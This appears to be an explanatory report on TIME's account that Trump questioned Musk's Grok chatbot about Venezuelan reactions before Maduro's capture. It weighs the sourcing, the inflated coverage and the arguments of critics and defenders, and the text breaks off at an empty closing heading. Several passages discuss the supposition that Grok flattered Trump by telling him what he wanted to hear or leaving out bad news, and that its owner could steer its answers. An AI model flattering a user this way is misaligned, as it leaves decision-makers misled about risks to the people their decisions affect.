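# The report that Trump asked Grok about Venezuela before Maduro's capture

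## What TIME reported and what had happened in Venezuela

On 1 October 2026, TIME magazine reported that President Donald Trump had spent hours questioning Grok, the AI chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, during an undisclosed meeting with Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. According to TIME, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York to face trial. TIME's account of the exchange comes from officials it did not name, and no transcript has appeared.

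The story is one passage in Eric Cortellessa's long profile *What Trump Has Built* (2026), which opens with Trump showing off a new White House helipad and the concrete skeleton of a ballroom, and covers much besides Venezuela. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), an article on a small website about AI, quotes the profile as saying that Trump has "marveled at AI's capabilities" since returning to office and is "increasingly in thrall to the tech executives courting him". Cortellessa seems to have included the Grok story to illustrate Trump's enthusiasm for AI rather than to reconstruct how Trump decided on the raid.

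### Who told TIME what

The passage has two layers of sourcing, which several retellings combine. TIME's account of the meeting came from one official who was present. In *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, a 30 October follow-up written with Nik Popli, Cortellessa (2026) still attributed the account to that one person. The official said Trump spent hours asking questions about his presidency and legacy, including the one about Venezuela. According to Bot Mutiny's retelling, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive dictator with very little popular support, and that many Venezuelans would probably be glad to see him fall.

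TIME cited a different source for Trump's opinion of the chatbot, writing that he, "according to officials, came away thinking Grok was ingenious." The sentence does not make clear how many officials said this, whether they included the witness from the meeting, or whether Trump told them his opinion or they guessed it from his manner.

The timing of the remark is also unclear. "Came away" suggests that Trump formed his opinion right after the exchange, but TIME places the remark after the street celebrations of January, as do House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) in a published letter to Trump about his AI chats. If Trump decided in December that Grok was ingenious, before he gave the order, that is some reason to think its answer influenced him. But if he decided it in January, he was admiring a forecast that had apparently come true, which is no evidence about whether the answer influenced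 the order.

The words in quotation marks may not be Grok's either. The House letter takes the answer from an article in TechCrunch, a technology news site, and quotes it as "deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate his downfall". The phrase "and that" is typical of reported speech. The sentence is a journalist's wording of an official's recollection, which TIME printed at least nine months after the meeting. The official was presumably also speaking after the capture, when the outcome was known, and people tend to remember predictions as closer to the outcome than they were.

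### What is missing

The published accounts don't give the day of the meeting or Trump's wording. A chatbot's answer can depend on how a question is worded, and a witness might summarise "How would Venezuelans react if we captured Maduro?" and "Wouldn't Venezuelans be thrilled to see the back of Maduro?" in the same way. Nobody has said who entered the question. Trump may have typed it or spoken it to Grok's voice mode, or Musk or an aide may have typed it for him. The version of Grok and its settings are also unknown. The accounts also leave out the hours of talk before and after the Venezuela question. Anything said to Grok earlier in the conversation could have affected its answer, and the rest of the talk might show whether Trump pressed the point or asked what could go wrong.

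The transcript TIME published is of its own interview with Trump at the White House on 28 September 2026, and TIME (2026) describes it as lightly edited. Cortellessa and the magazine's editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs, opened by asking about Trump's dinner the night before with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and whether Trump still disagreed with Amodei's views on AI safety. Trump talked about Amodei and the danger of regulating companies out of business, and did not mention Grok in his reply. None of the outlets that retold the December story quotes Trump on it. The follow-up of 30 October is perhaps better evidence that he had not confirmed it, because Cortellessa was still citing an anonymous witness when on-the-record confirmation from the president would have been far stronger.

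As of early December 2026, no confirmation or denial from Trump, Musk or xAI has surfaced. Bot Mutiny pointed out on 11 October that TIME's report included no response from any of them, or from the White House, about the Grok exchange. The closest to an official reaction came in late October, after the House Democrats had asked Trump whether he had "actually been soliciting advice" from the chatbot. An unnamed White House official told Politico, "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law." The statement neither confirms nor denies that Trump used Grok. Kimmins (2026) relayed it on 29 October in the Daily Beast article *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*.

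The story has gone two months without a denial, which makes it a little more credible because it names a room, a month and a guest, any of which would be easy to dispute. Together with a first-hand witness, this makes it reasonable to believe that the meeting took place and that Trump asked something of this kind, but the evidence is not strong enough to rely on the exact words.

### Maduro, the boat strikes and the capture

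Maduro had led Venezuela since 2013, when he succeeded Hugo Chávez. The opposition and the US government said he had stayed in power by stealing the July 2024 election. American prosecutors had brought drug charges against him years before the raid.

In September 2025 the US military began attacking boats near Venezuela that Trump said were smuggling drugs into the United States. Tomazin (2026) noted in the Daily Beast article *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* that he presented no evidence for this. The strikes were still going on at the time of the December meeting, so Trump was already using force in the region when he asked Grok the question. That makes it less of an idle hypothetical, whatever stage the planning of the raid had reached by then.

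At around 2 am in Caracas on 3 January, US helicopters flew over the city while explosions sounded below, according to the WIRED article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. A few hours later, Trump announced on Truth Social, his social network, that the United States had captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and taken them out of the country. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, later posted about their indictment in the Southern District of New York, the federal court district that includes Manhattan. In a speech, Trump described an assault on a "heavily-fortified military fortress in the heart of Caracas", with most of the city's lights out, according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats. He also said that the United States would "run the country" until a proper transition, as CBS News reported in *Trump says "we're going to run" Venezuela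 until peaceful transition takes place*.

On 5 January federal agents led Maduro in handcuffs from a Manhattan helipad to the courthouse. He and Flores pleaded not guilty to charges of narco-terrorism conspiracy, according to a February NBC News report, *Trump says Venezuela's acting leader 'has to say' Nicolás Maduro*. Tomazin reported that Maduro was still in US custody and fighting the case when TIME's profile came out in October.

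Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took the oath as president, and the opposition did not take power. Atlanta Black Star (2026) described her and other officials as defiant at first, especially once Trump talked of running Venezuela and its oil operations. Fortune (2026) reported that Venezuelans lined up outside grocery stores and gas stations on the day of the capture. It also quoted Ryan Berg of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, about the new leadership. He was "a bit skeptical this can work out long term", partly because of Rodríguez's long history with Maduro.

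She proved to be a useful partner for Washington. In February she told NBC News that Maduro and Flores were both innocent, while Trump kept praising her leadership and the prospects for Venezuelan oil. In TIME's profile, Trump cites her elevation and Maduro's removal as proof that American power gets results. Venezuela has not held elections since. When a reporter asked about them later in 2026, Trump said in footage carried by PBS that Venezuelans were "not really ready for them yet."

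### Grok and its owner

Grok is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and composes its answers a piece at a time. xAI released it in 2023 and built it into X, Musk's social network. Grok can search the web and posts on X before it answers, so Tomazin's statement to readers that its answers simply reflect its training material is incomplete. An answer about public feeling in Venezuela could depend a good deal on whether Grok searched and whose posts it found, which is one reason the missing version and settings matter. xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grok 4.1 that November, so more than one model was in circulation by December.

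When Musk was in the room with Trump in December, his company xAI was already selling Grok to the US government. The Pentagon signed a deal for Grok in July 2025, and The Nation (2026) put the value of its contracts at $200 million or more. Musk had much larger government business through his rocket company, SpaceX, which won contracts worth more than $6 billion from the US Space Force in 2025. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

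Musk had also only recently regained Trump's favour. He ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting drive, in the first months of the second term. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Iwayemi, 2026) reproduces a photograph of him beside Trump in the Oval Office on 30 May 2025, at a press conference to mark his departure. Within days they were attacking each other in public, first over a spending bill and then over Trump's past acquaintance with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By the autumn they were appearing together again.

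Not everyone in the White House had warmed to Musk again. In mid-December, the month of the meeting, Fortune (2025) reported on an interview in which Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, said that Musk had overstepped at DOGE and called him "a complete solo actor" and "an odd, odd duck". After Maduro's capture, Musk published a series of posts praising Trump. One of them shared an AI-generated video of Venezuelans weeping with gratitude, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Falls for Fake Video of Venezuelans Celebrating Trump*. On 29 September 2026, the day after TIME's interview, Musk returned to the White House for a lunch with other technology executives.

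### How the claim grew

TIME's claim about Venezuela was fairly modest. It reported that Trump asked Grok for a forecast of how people would react and got one. Other outlets had exaggerated the claim within two days.

The Spanish news agency EFE stayed close to TIME's report. Its story, which La Verdad ran as *Time revela que Trump consultó a la IA Grok* (2026), says Trump consulted Grok on how Venezuelans would react to a capture. The technology site Gizmodo wrote that he asked about "potential blowback", as quoted in The Stochastic Parrot's *Time reports Trump spent hours consulting Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026), an automated comparison of the coverage. This small change makes Trump seem to be checking for risks, because "blowback" covers only bad reactions.

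TechCrunch's headline, "Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Reportedly Encouraged Trump to Capture Venezuela's President", reverses the roles, with Grok acting on Trump. The verb is defensible, since telling a man who is thinking about a raid that the locals will cheer may well encourage him. But most readers will take "encouraged" to mean that Grok recommended the raid or that Trump asked whether to launch it, and TIME reported neither. On the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the wording grew stronger within a day. On 2 October the site wrote that Trump "consulted" Grok, in the headline of *Трамп консультувався з Grok перед операцією із захоплення Мадуро* (InternetUA, 2026). The next day Сизов (2026) wrote that Grok "incited" Trump, in *Стало відомо, що Grok підбурював Трампа до захоплення президента Венесуели*, which was apparently based on TechCrunch's article.

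Some coverage then suggested that Grok had led Trump to act. Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026) asked whether it had, while the Daily Beast asserted that Trump "Got Talked Into a War". Charlie Warzel, a technology journalist, had already written of "Grok arguably leading Trump into war" in a post on the day of publication. A user of the link-sharing site Drudge Retort, reinheitsgebot (2026), passed on his post in *Trump Consulted Musk's Grok Before Abducting Venezuela's President*.

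Smaller errors in the body of the articles have a similar effect. Tomazin begins by saying Trump spent hours asking Grok whether Venezuelans would celebrate. In TIME's account, he spent those hours on his presidency and legacy in general, and the word "celebrate" came from Grok's answer. Moving it into the question makes Trump sound as if he was seeking that answer. The headline over Kimmins's article refers to "sessions", but TIME described one meeting. Сизов attributes the "ingenious" remark to the same source as the rest, which hides the second layer of sourcing. The House Democrats write that Trump "sought the chatbot's advice". InternetUA's first article ends with perhaps the most careful sentence in the early coverage, which says that the published information does not establish that Grok's answer determined Trump's decision, and that no public record of the conversation exists.

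The same headlines also use different words for what happened to Maduro, and each word carries a legal position. "Arrest" implies a warrant and an officer with the authority to carry it out. That suits the administration, which had an indictment ready and whose president spoke of bringing an "outlaw dictator" to "justice". It is also consistent with American case law, because the Supreme Court has held since the nineteenth century that a court may try a defendant even if the government seized him irregularly. But an American warrant has no force in Caracas. International law does not let a state send agents to seize people on another state's territory without its consent, and critics who focus on this say "kidnapping" or "abduction".

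"Capture" is a military term that leaves open whether the operation was legal, which is probably why so many news outlets used it. The word is still not quite neutral, because a capture is an act of war or close to it, which raises the question of whether Congress had approved one.

Hardly any of the sources stick to one term for what happened to Maduro. Trump's speech said the military, "working with US law enforcement", had "successfully captured" him, which combines two of the theories in one sentence. The Stochastic Parrot found that Gizmodo referred to a kidnapping in its headline but used "capture", "seize" and "raid" in the article. The Spanish site Libertad Digital's *Trump consultó a Grok, la inteligencia artificial de Musk* (2026) has "captura" in its headline and the "arresto" of a "tirano" (tyrant) in its summary. Even the House Judiciary Committee Democrats, who regard the operation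 as unauthorised, describe Trump ordering an attack to "capture President Maduro" and, in the next sentence, Venezuelan exiles celebrating his "arrest".

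## Three readings of the report

Alarm was the most common reaction to the Grok story in October 2026, and outlets that called Maduro's capture a kidnapping or an illegal invasion tended to share it. Others have argued, mainly about other politicians, that asking a chatbot is ordinary and sometimes useful. Sceptics reply to both groups that TIME's anecdote proves very little. These views overlap, since someone can think both that Trump's question was harmless and that the anecdote proves little.

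### The House letter

Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, made the fullest case for alarm in the House letter (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). The letter is dated 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, and Cortellessa pointed out that the two men would be in line to chair those committees if Democrats won the House. So they had a reason to make the episode sound as bad as possible, and they called Grok a "Hitler-friendly chatbot with a predilection for child pornography", but their arguments are better than that phrase suggests.

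Raskin and Garcia begin by asking Trump whether he has been taking advice from Grok, and they make what follows conditional on the answer ("If so"). A page later they drop the condition and write "you consulted Grok" as fact. Their footnotes about the meeting cite only TIME's profile and TechCrunch's article about that profile, so they apparently knew only what TIME had published about it.

Raskin and Garcia first object that Trump consulted Grok "but not Congress". The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and they accuse Trump of circumventing it. They also accuse him of using a technology in foreign policy that is "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone". As examples of its errors, they cite reports that AI contributed to a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship and to a strike on an Iranian school.

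The complaint about Congress would stand even if Trump had never used Grok, because ordering an attack without authorisation bypasses Congress either way. A chatbot could also mislead a president just as easily if he had asked Congress first. Still, the contrast between asking Grok and asking Congress has some force, because a president who seeks authority from Congress has to explain himself to several hundred people who can demand evidence, ask what happens after the raid, and refuse. Grok has no power to stop an attack. A president who has spent hours with a chatbot may well feel that he has tested his plan, even though nobody who could block it has heard it.

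They next argue that "unsecured use of AI chatbots" by Trump and his closest advisers creates "acute national security risks". A question to a commercial chatbot normally goes to the company's servers. Anyone who learned that Trump was asking how Venezuelans would react to their president's capture would know he was considering it. Maduro's government could then have moved or hidden him.

Raskin and Garcia present this as part of a pattern of carelessness. They recall that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had shared details of upcoming US strikes with his wife, brother and personal lawyer over unsecured channels, and they mention a soldier charged over bets on Maduro's fall. They also point to Musk's business in China, which was one of Maduro's closest allies. In a footnote, they cite Newsweek's figure that Tesla, Musk's car company, took $4.7 billion in revenue from China between April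 and June 2026, about 17 percent of its quarterly total.

Those who call the exchange reckless offer no evidence that anyone at xAI read it or passed it on. Their argument doesn't really need any, since exposing a secret is reckless even if nobody picks it up. A bigger problem is that they are guessing when they call Grok "unsecured", because the version is unknown. TIME's passage also doesn't mention Trump's advisers using chatbots.

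Finally, Raskin and Garcia argue that Trump's use of AI lets in "malign influence from unknown and unaccountable third parties", because companies can adjust chatbots "to suit the commercial, political, or personal agendas of their designers". The third party they have in mind is Musk. House Oversight Democrats (2026) quoted this part of the letter in their press release of 29 October, including the line about an "unelected oligarch" who may be influencing policy through "his AI-generated alter ego".

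When Musk tells Trump what he thinks about Venezuela, Trump knows whose opinion it is and can allow for Musk's interests. An answer from Grok sounds more like a summary of what is known, and Trump can't see what instructions xAI has given Grok or when it last changed them. Raskin and Garcia list Grok's scandals, including the antisemitic posts that followed Musk's attempt to make it less "politically correct", and these are decent evidence that Musk can change how Grok behaves and has done so. But none of the scandals concerns Venezuela, and Musk was in the room with Trump in December, so he hardly needed a chatbot to pass on his opinion.

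If Grok's answer had no effect on Trump, the security argument would still hold, because the risk came from asking the question. The complaint about Congress would also hold. The worries about errors and Musk's agenda would then apply to the next time. That is perhaps why Raskin and Garcia end with a modest request that the White House keep the chats and brief them by 11 November.

### What commentators added

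In the post that reinheitsgebot shared, Charlie Warzel said that he had long wanted a sense of whether and how Trump used chatbots, and he found the anecdote "extremely bracing". He claimed that Grok had "arguably" led Trump into war, but gave no argument for it. He seems to have been struck partly by learning anything at all about Trump's use of chatbots. Anyone could see that Trump posted AI-generated pictures, but it was much harder to find out whether he also asked chatbots for advice.

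The left-wing news site Truthout published a more detailed attack, *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion of Venezuela* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang placed Trump's question within a campaign that already included boat strikes and, since that December, the seizure of Venezuelan oil tankers, all of which she regards as illegal. She wrote that Trump wanted Grok's input on his "planned kidnapping" of Maduro, and added that chatbots like Grok tend to heap praise on their users. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the broader tendency of chatbots to tell users what they appear to want to hear.

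If Trump had already planned the kidnapping, it is a little odd to say, as Zhang also does, that Grok encouraged him to carry out the invasion, but both could be true if he was wavering. People sometimes go to a friend who will agree with them, and that agreement can persuade them to act. Her headline, in which Trump *uses* Grok to help talk himself into something, may describe this better than the headlines that make Grok the instigator. However, the answer that TIME reported contains no praise of Trump. If Grok was sycophantic, it was by leaving out bad news, and nobody can check that without the rest of the conversation.

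Tomazin linked the Venezuelan operation to the war with Iran, which was in its seventh month when she wrote. She said the operation's decisiveness emboldened Trump to expect a similarly swift success in Iran. If so, and if Grok's answer helped bring about the capture, then one exchange with a chatbot had consequences well beyond Venezuela. Both are big assumptions, and she gave no source for the first.

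Under reinheitsgebot's post, a reader called Zed wrote that Trump "shook the magic eight ball and followed its advice." A Magic 8-Ball is a toy that gives random answers, so this complaint differs from the one about Musk's alter ego. If Grok's answers are random, Musk isn't steering policy through them. A third complaint is that Grok mostly gives users the answer they want, which would mean Trump was in effect consulting himself. Critics often treat these complaints as one because all three are reasons to distrust Grok, but they call for different remedies. A more accurate model would help with random errors but not with a biased owner. Asking several companies' chatbots might expose a biased owner, but it wouldn't help much if they all give the user the answer he wants.

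Some of the alarmed coverage went well beyond TIME's report. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, Макарычев (2026) published *Time: Трамп советовался с чат-ботом, как лучше захватить Мадуро* ("Time: Trump consulted a chatbot on how best to seize Maduro"). The article also suggests that Trump began the boat strikes in September 2025 on the chatbot's advice. According to the TIME passage reproduced on the website Political Wire in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), however, Trump was already ordering the strikes at the time of the December meeting. Moscow had been an ally of Maduro, and a story in which a chatbot runs American foreign policy suits a Russian state newspaper.

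### The case for asking a chatbot

Nobody seems to have publicly defended Trump's use of Grok. The unnamed White House official whose words Kimmins relayed defended only the record-keeping. This may be because anyone in the administration who defended the conversation would have to confirm that it took place. Even Musk, who has a commercial interest in telling people that the president finds Grok ingenious, has apparently not commented on the story. The case for Trump's use of Grok therefore has to draw on general arguments and on the example of politicians elsewhere who have admitted to using chatbots.

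Presidents have always asked donors, old friends and television hosts for their opinions. Few people would think that a president who asked a golf partner how Venezuelans would react had handed over the decision. xAI has trained Grok on far more text about Venezuela than most golf partners have read. The question TIME reported was also a request for a forecast, which Trump could compare with what his intelligence agencies told him. On this view, it would be worrying if a president asked only one source, or stopped asking when he heard an answer he liked. TIME's passage doesn't show whether Trump did either.

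A chatbot might also be franker than the staff. Aides know they risk losing access or their jobs if they tell the president that a favourite plan is foolish, while Grok has no job to lose. Valentin Bogdanov, a Russian state television journalist, came closest to making this point about Trump, though he was being ironic. *Богданов: Трамп нашел себе нового суперсоветника* (Ананьева, 2026) quotes him as saying that Trump's new "super-adviser" doesn't argue, scheme, quarrel with colleagues, threaten to resign, or leak secrets to the New York Times and CNN.

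Read literally, Bogdanov's list describes what makes human advisers tiresome. Some of those things are useful, though. When a defense secretary threatens to resign over a plan, the president learns how bad an experienced person thinks it is, and Grok can't send him that signal. Bogdanov's first item, that the chatbot doesn't argue, also conflicts with the idea that it will be frank. Having no career removes one reason to flatter the president, but companies train chatbots partly on what users approve of, which may well lead them to flatter him anyway.

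Ulf Kristersson defended his own use of chatbots while he was prime minister of Sweden. In August 2025 he told the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French rival, quite often, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". According to the Guardian, which reported on the row that followed, he said he asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite.

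The question about the complete opposite is the best part of his defence. Most of the people around a prime minister share his politics, so asking a chatbot to argue the other side is an easy way to hear what they leave out. The chatbot is also less likely to be sycophantic when the user has asked for disagreement. Trump may have done something similar during those hours with Grok, but TIME's witness mentioned only the forecast.

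Critics objected to Kristersson's use of chatbots. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said that AI could not give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and reflected the views of the people who built it. She warned that relying on it for simple things would lead to overconfidence, and added, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." The newspaper Aftonbladet accused Kristersson of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, advised against putting sensitive information into ChatGPT. Kristersson's spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them to get a rough idea.

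More than a year later, Raskin and Garcia made much the same objections to Trump's use of Grok. Dignum's line about voting is catchy but a bit unfair, since Swedes didn't vote for Kristersson's speechwriters or friends either, and they can hold him responsible for whatever advice he takes. Her warning about overconfidence is harder to answer. A leader who gets good answers to easy questions will probably trust the chatbot with harder ones, and he may not notice when its answers get worse. Samuelsson's reply about sensitive information worked for Kristersson, but it would hardly work for Trump, who reportedly asked about capturing a foreign president a few weeks before he ordered it.

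Outsiders know more about how Peter Kyle used ChatGPT, because New Scientist published his prompts in March 2025, when he was the UK's technology secretary. The magazine had obtained them under the UK's freedom of information law. Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what "quantum", "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he got from officials.

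Asking what "quantum" means, as the technology secretary did, is arguably one of the better uses of a chatbot. A minister who is embarrassed to ask an expert a basic question may otherwise go into a meeting without understanding the term, and a slightly wrong definition does little harm. Publishing the secretary's questions also removed most of the controversy, because people could see how mundane they were. If Trump's questions were equally mundane apart from the one about Venezuela, publishing them would be a good way to defend him.

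By 2026 chatbots had come closer to military decisions. Макарычев reports that the head of the Pentagon's AI division said in June that the US military had used a government version of Grok in deploying forces and striking targets. If he is right, this gives some support to the view that Trump was only catching up with his own armed forces. But a military that buys an AI system can test it and restrict what staff may use it for, and there is no sign that anyone did this before Trump questioned Grok in the Oval Office.

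### How little one anecdote proves

The sceptical view appears mostly as a caveat in news reports. AFP wrote in *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), published by The Korea Times, that "no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation." It also noted that the other cases in the House letter, those of the Chinese ship and the Iranian school, do not establish a role for Grok. InternetUA's similar caution came from ZN.UA, another Ukrainian site.

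Those sentences leave out much of the case for this view. Trump asked Grok about Venezuela in December and ordered the raid in January, but he must have heard many other opinions in between. Readers know about Grok's because it makes a good story. If an intelligence analyst had told him the same thing on the same day, no official would have bothered to mention it to TIME. Grok's reported answer was also fairly common. Many people in Washington already thought Maduro was an unpopular dictator, and Trump was treating him as an enemy before he asked.

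One meeting also doesn't establish a habit. Goddard's headline is about how Trump uses AI chatbots, but the passage beneath it describes a single occasion, when Grok's owner was visiting. Musk may simply have been showing off his product. Trump could rely on chatbots much more or much less on an ordinary day, with no technology executive in the room. TIME's witness presumably also had some reason for talking, and nobody outside the magazine knows what it was. The story would have suited someone who wanted to make Trump look gullible or Grok look brilliant.

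These are good reasons not to believe that Grok caused the raid, but weaker reasons to believe that it had no influence. Almost no single piece of advice to a president would meet AFP's standard of "determined," and most of the critics claim something less, such as that Grok encouraged Trump. Hardly anyone has seen the conversation, so there would be little public evidence of influence even if Grok had influenced him a lot. Raskin and Garcia could accept all of this and say that it is why they want the records. Their argument about security doesn't depend on whether Grok influenced Trump, only on the fact that he asked.

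### Where the readings part

The disagreement turns on five questions:

- Did Grok's answer make Trump any more likely to order the capture?
- Did Venezuelans react as Grok reportedly predicted, and was their reaction what Trump most needed to know about?
- Is a chatbot's advice on using force reliable enough to be worth having, given that it can make mistakes and tends to agree with the user?
- Who outside the room could see Trump's question, and could Musk or xAI shape the answer?
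- Does the law require the White House to keep the chats?

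## Did Grok's answer affect the decision?

Grok's answer probably didn't change Trump's mind about seizing Maduro. The US military had already spent months preparing the operation when he asked, and the reasons he gave for it afterwards had little to do with how Venezuelans would feel. But he seems to have approved the raid after the December meeting, so the answer could have made him more comfortable with a plan he already liked.

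### From the boat strikes to the final order

Much of the timeline comes from General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who described the preparations at Trump's press conference on 3 January. The transcript is in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026). Trump, senators and reporters gave the other dates.

- September 2025: US forces began striking boats that Trump accused of carrying drugs, and then built up in the region over several months. Trump had long threatened to hit targets on Venezuelan soil as well, as Finley, Toropin and Garcia Cano (2026), in *A timeline of U.S. military escalation against Venezuela leading to Maduro's capture*, recalled for the Associated Press.
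- October: Trump confirmed that he had authorised the CIA to operate inside Venezuela. Caine later said that intelligence agencies had worked for months to learn how Maduro moved, where he lived, what he ate and what pets he kept.
- November: Trump spoke to Maduro by phone. On 24 November the State Department's designation of the Cartel de los Soles, the drug network that US prosecutors accused Maduro of leading, as a terrorist organisation took effect.
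- Early December: "our force was set", Caine said, "pending a series of aligned events."
- Mid-December: US forces seized an oil tanker off the Venezuelan coast, and on 16 December Trump ordered a "blockade" of sanctioned tankers. Three days later NBC published an interview in which he said of war with Venezuela, "I don't rule it out, no," as Cyprus Mail's *Trump says he is not ruling out war with Venezuela* (2025) relayed.
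- 23 December: Justice Department lawyers signed a memo approving the operation.
- About 30 December: the raid nearly went ahead, but the weather was too bad.
- 2 January, 10:46 pm in Washington: Trump gave the final order. The helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 1:01 am and were back over the sea with him and his wife by 3:29.

The rehearsals are harder to date. Trump told Fox News that special forces had practised on a house "identical to the one they went into," according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026). They had presumably done most of this practice before Caine considered the force ready. The Aviationist (2026) also mentioned a December drone strike inside Venezuela, which reports attributed to the CIA, and said that other US operations abroad had helped delay the raid.

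TIME reported that the December meeting took place in the Oval Office but did not give the date. Trump left Washington on 19 December and apparently spent the rest of the month in Florida. He was flying back on 4 January when he took the questions recorded in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents' *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2026). If the meeting was in the Oval Office, he probably questioned Grok between 1 and 19 December. The force was ready or nearly ready by then, and he may have asked Grok the same week he ordered the blockade.

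It is less clear when Trump approved the raid. The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) reported on 3 January that he had authorised it several days earlier and left the precise timing to Pentagon officials and special operations planners. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the raid had been due to start four days earlier, so he must have approved it by about 30 December. Senator Lindsey Graham, who had discussed Venezuela with Trump on New Year's Day, told Axios that the operation had been "formulating" for a couple of weeks. Caine spoke of months of planning, but he and Graham may have meant different things, since officers can work on a plan for months before a president seriously considers using it. In a January letter calling for congressional hearings, Senator Bennet's office (2026) still asked when Trump had authorised the capture.

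The most likely order is that the military got ready, Trump questioned Grok, and Trump approved the raid a week or more later. Grok's answer could therefore have influenced him, even though the force was already prepared. Trump said on 3 January that the military had also prepared a second, "much bigger" attack, which he probably wouldn't need. He might have called off the first one too if Maduro had agreed to leave. He said he had told Maduro to surrender and "actually thought he was pretty close to doing so". According to The Boston Globe, Trump also said he had vetoed a deal to avert the raid after Maduro offered the United States access to Venezuelan oil. Maduro's choices in December probably affected the decision more than anyone's forecast of how Venezuelans would react.

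Graham said on Air Force One that Trump had told him right after the 2024 election, "I'm going to clean up our backyard." This suggests that Trump had been set on removing Maduro for more than a year, in which case nothing Grok told him in December would have mattered much. But Graham was praising Trump in his presence, and the backyard he described also included Cuba and Colombia. Trump could have wanted all three governments gone without having decided to raid Caracas in January.

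### What other advisers told him

The CIA's advice was closest in subject to Grok's. The Wall Street Journal reported in January that officials had presented Trump with a classified CIA assessment of who could govern if Maduro lost power. According to the Journal, the agency's analysts thought senior members of Maduro's government, including Delcy Rodríguez, were best placed to keep the country stable in the short term. They expected the opposition to struggle against security forces loyal to the old government.

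Trump's next steps closely matched this advice. On 3 January he said that the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, lacked "the support within, or the respect within the country", and he dealt with Rodríguez instead. He may have had other reasons to prefer Rodríguez, but the match is at least some evidence that he listened to the CIA. Similar evidence for Grok is hard to find. Its reported answer was just as consistent with putting the opposition in charge, since people who are glad to see a dictator fall might well want his opponents to replace him.

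Military planners advised Trump on whether the raid could work and when to launch it. Caine said that it was key to choose a day that would limit harm to civilians and preserve surprise, and that the failure of one part would have endangered the whole mission. Such a failure was apparently Trump's greatest worry. In *President Trump Speaks with Reporters from the New York Times* (2026), a transcript from Senate Democrats, he says that while he watched the raid he feared a "Jimmy Carter disaster that destroyed his entire administration". He meant the failed attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran, when helicopters broke down in the desert and one crashed. Unlike a replica house or a good weather forecast, a prediction that many Venezuelans would celebrate couldn't ease that fear, because the helicopters might crash anyway.

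Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has spoken mostly about the case for the raid, not his private advice to Trump. At the press conference he said Maduro had turned down several "very generous offers" and chosen to "play around" with a president who means what he says. Rubio had called for Maduro's removal for years as a senator from Florida, so he is unlikely to have urged caution. If he made the same case to Trump in December, the argument was that Trump's threats would look empty unless he acted, which would give Trump a reason to go ahead whether Venezuelans celebrated or not.

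The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, wrote the memo of 23 December. The department released a redacted version in January. The lawyers concluded that Trump could order the operation without Congress, because they did not expect it to grow into a war in the constitutional sense. They relied on assurances that there was no plan for a long and substantial campaign, and they did not decide whether the operation would break international law.

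Given the memo's date, someone in the administration must have asked for the opinion before 23 December, so lawyers were studying a specific operation within days of the December meeting, and perhaps already at the time of it. Their argument does not consider Venezuelans' feelings about Maduro, but the way Venezuelans responded to the raid might have mattered to it. If large numbers had taken up arms against the Americans, the raid could have turned into the kind of war that the lawyers said Congress would have to approve. A forecast of celebrations therefore suited the plan, although nobody has suggested that the lawyers knew about Grok's answer.

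Trump gave two accounts of what he had told the oil companies. When a reporter on Air Force One asked whether he had spoken to them before the operation, he said, "Before and after." Cameron (2026) reported the remark in Newsweek, which also ran a story headlined "Oil Companies Contradict Donald Trump's Remarks on Venezuela Consultation". On 5 January Trump told NBC News that the administration hadn't briefed the companies on the raid itself. "But we've been talking to the concept of, 'what if we did it?'" he said.

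"What if we did it?" is very close to the question TIME says Trump asked Grok. If Trump's second account is right, the administration was also trying out the idea on oil executives, and Grok's answer was one of several outside reactions he could consider. That would make it less likely that any one of these conversations settled the matter, especially the one with Grok, which couldn't invest in Venezuela as the oil companies could.

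In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used a different chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir. The Journal was describing the military's use of AI on its own systems, and did not specify exactly what Claude had done. Its report has no bearing on whether a conversation with Grok influenced Trump.

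### What Congress knew

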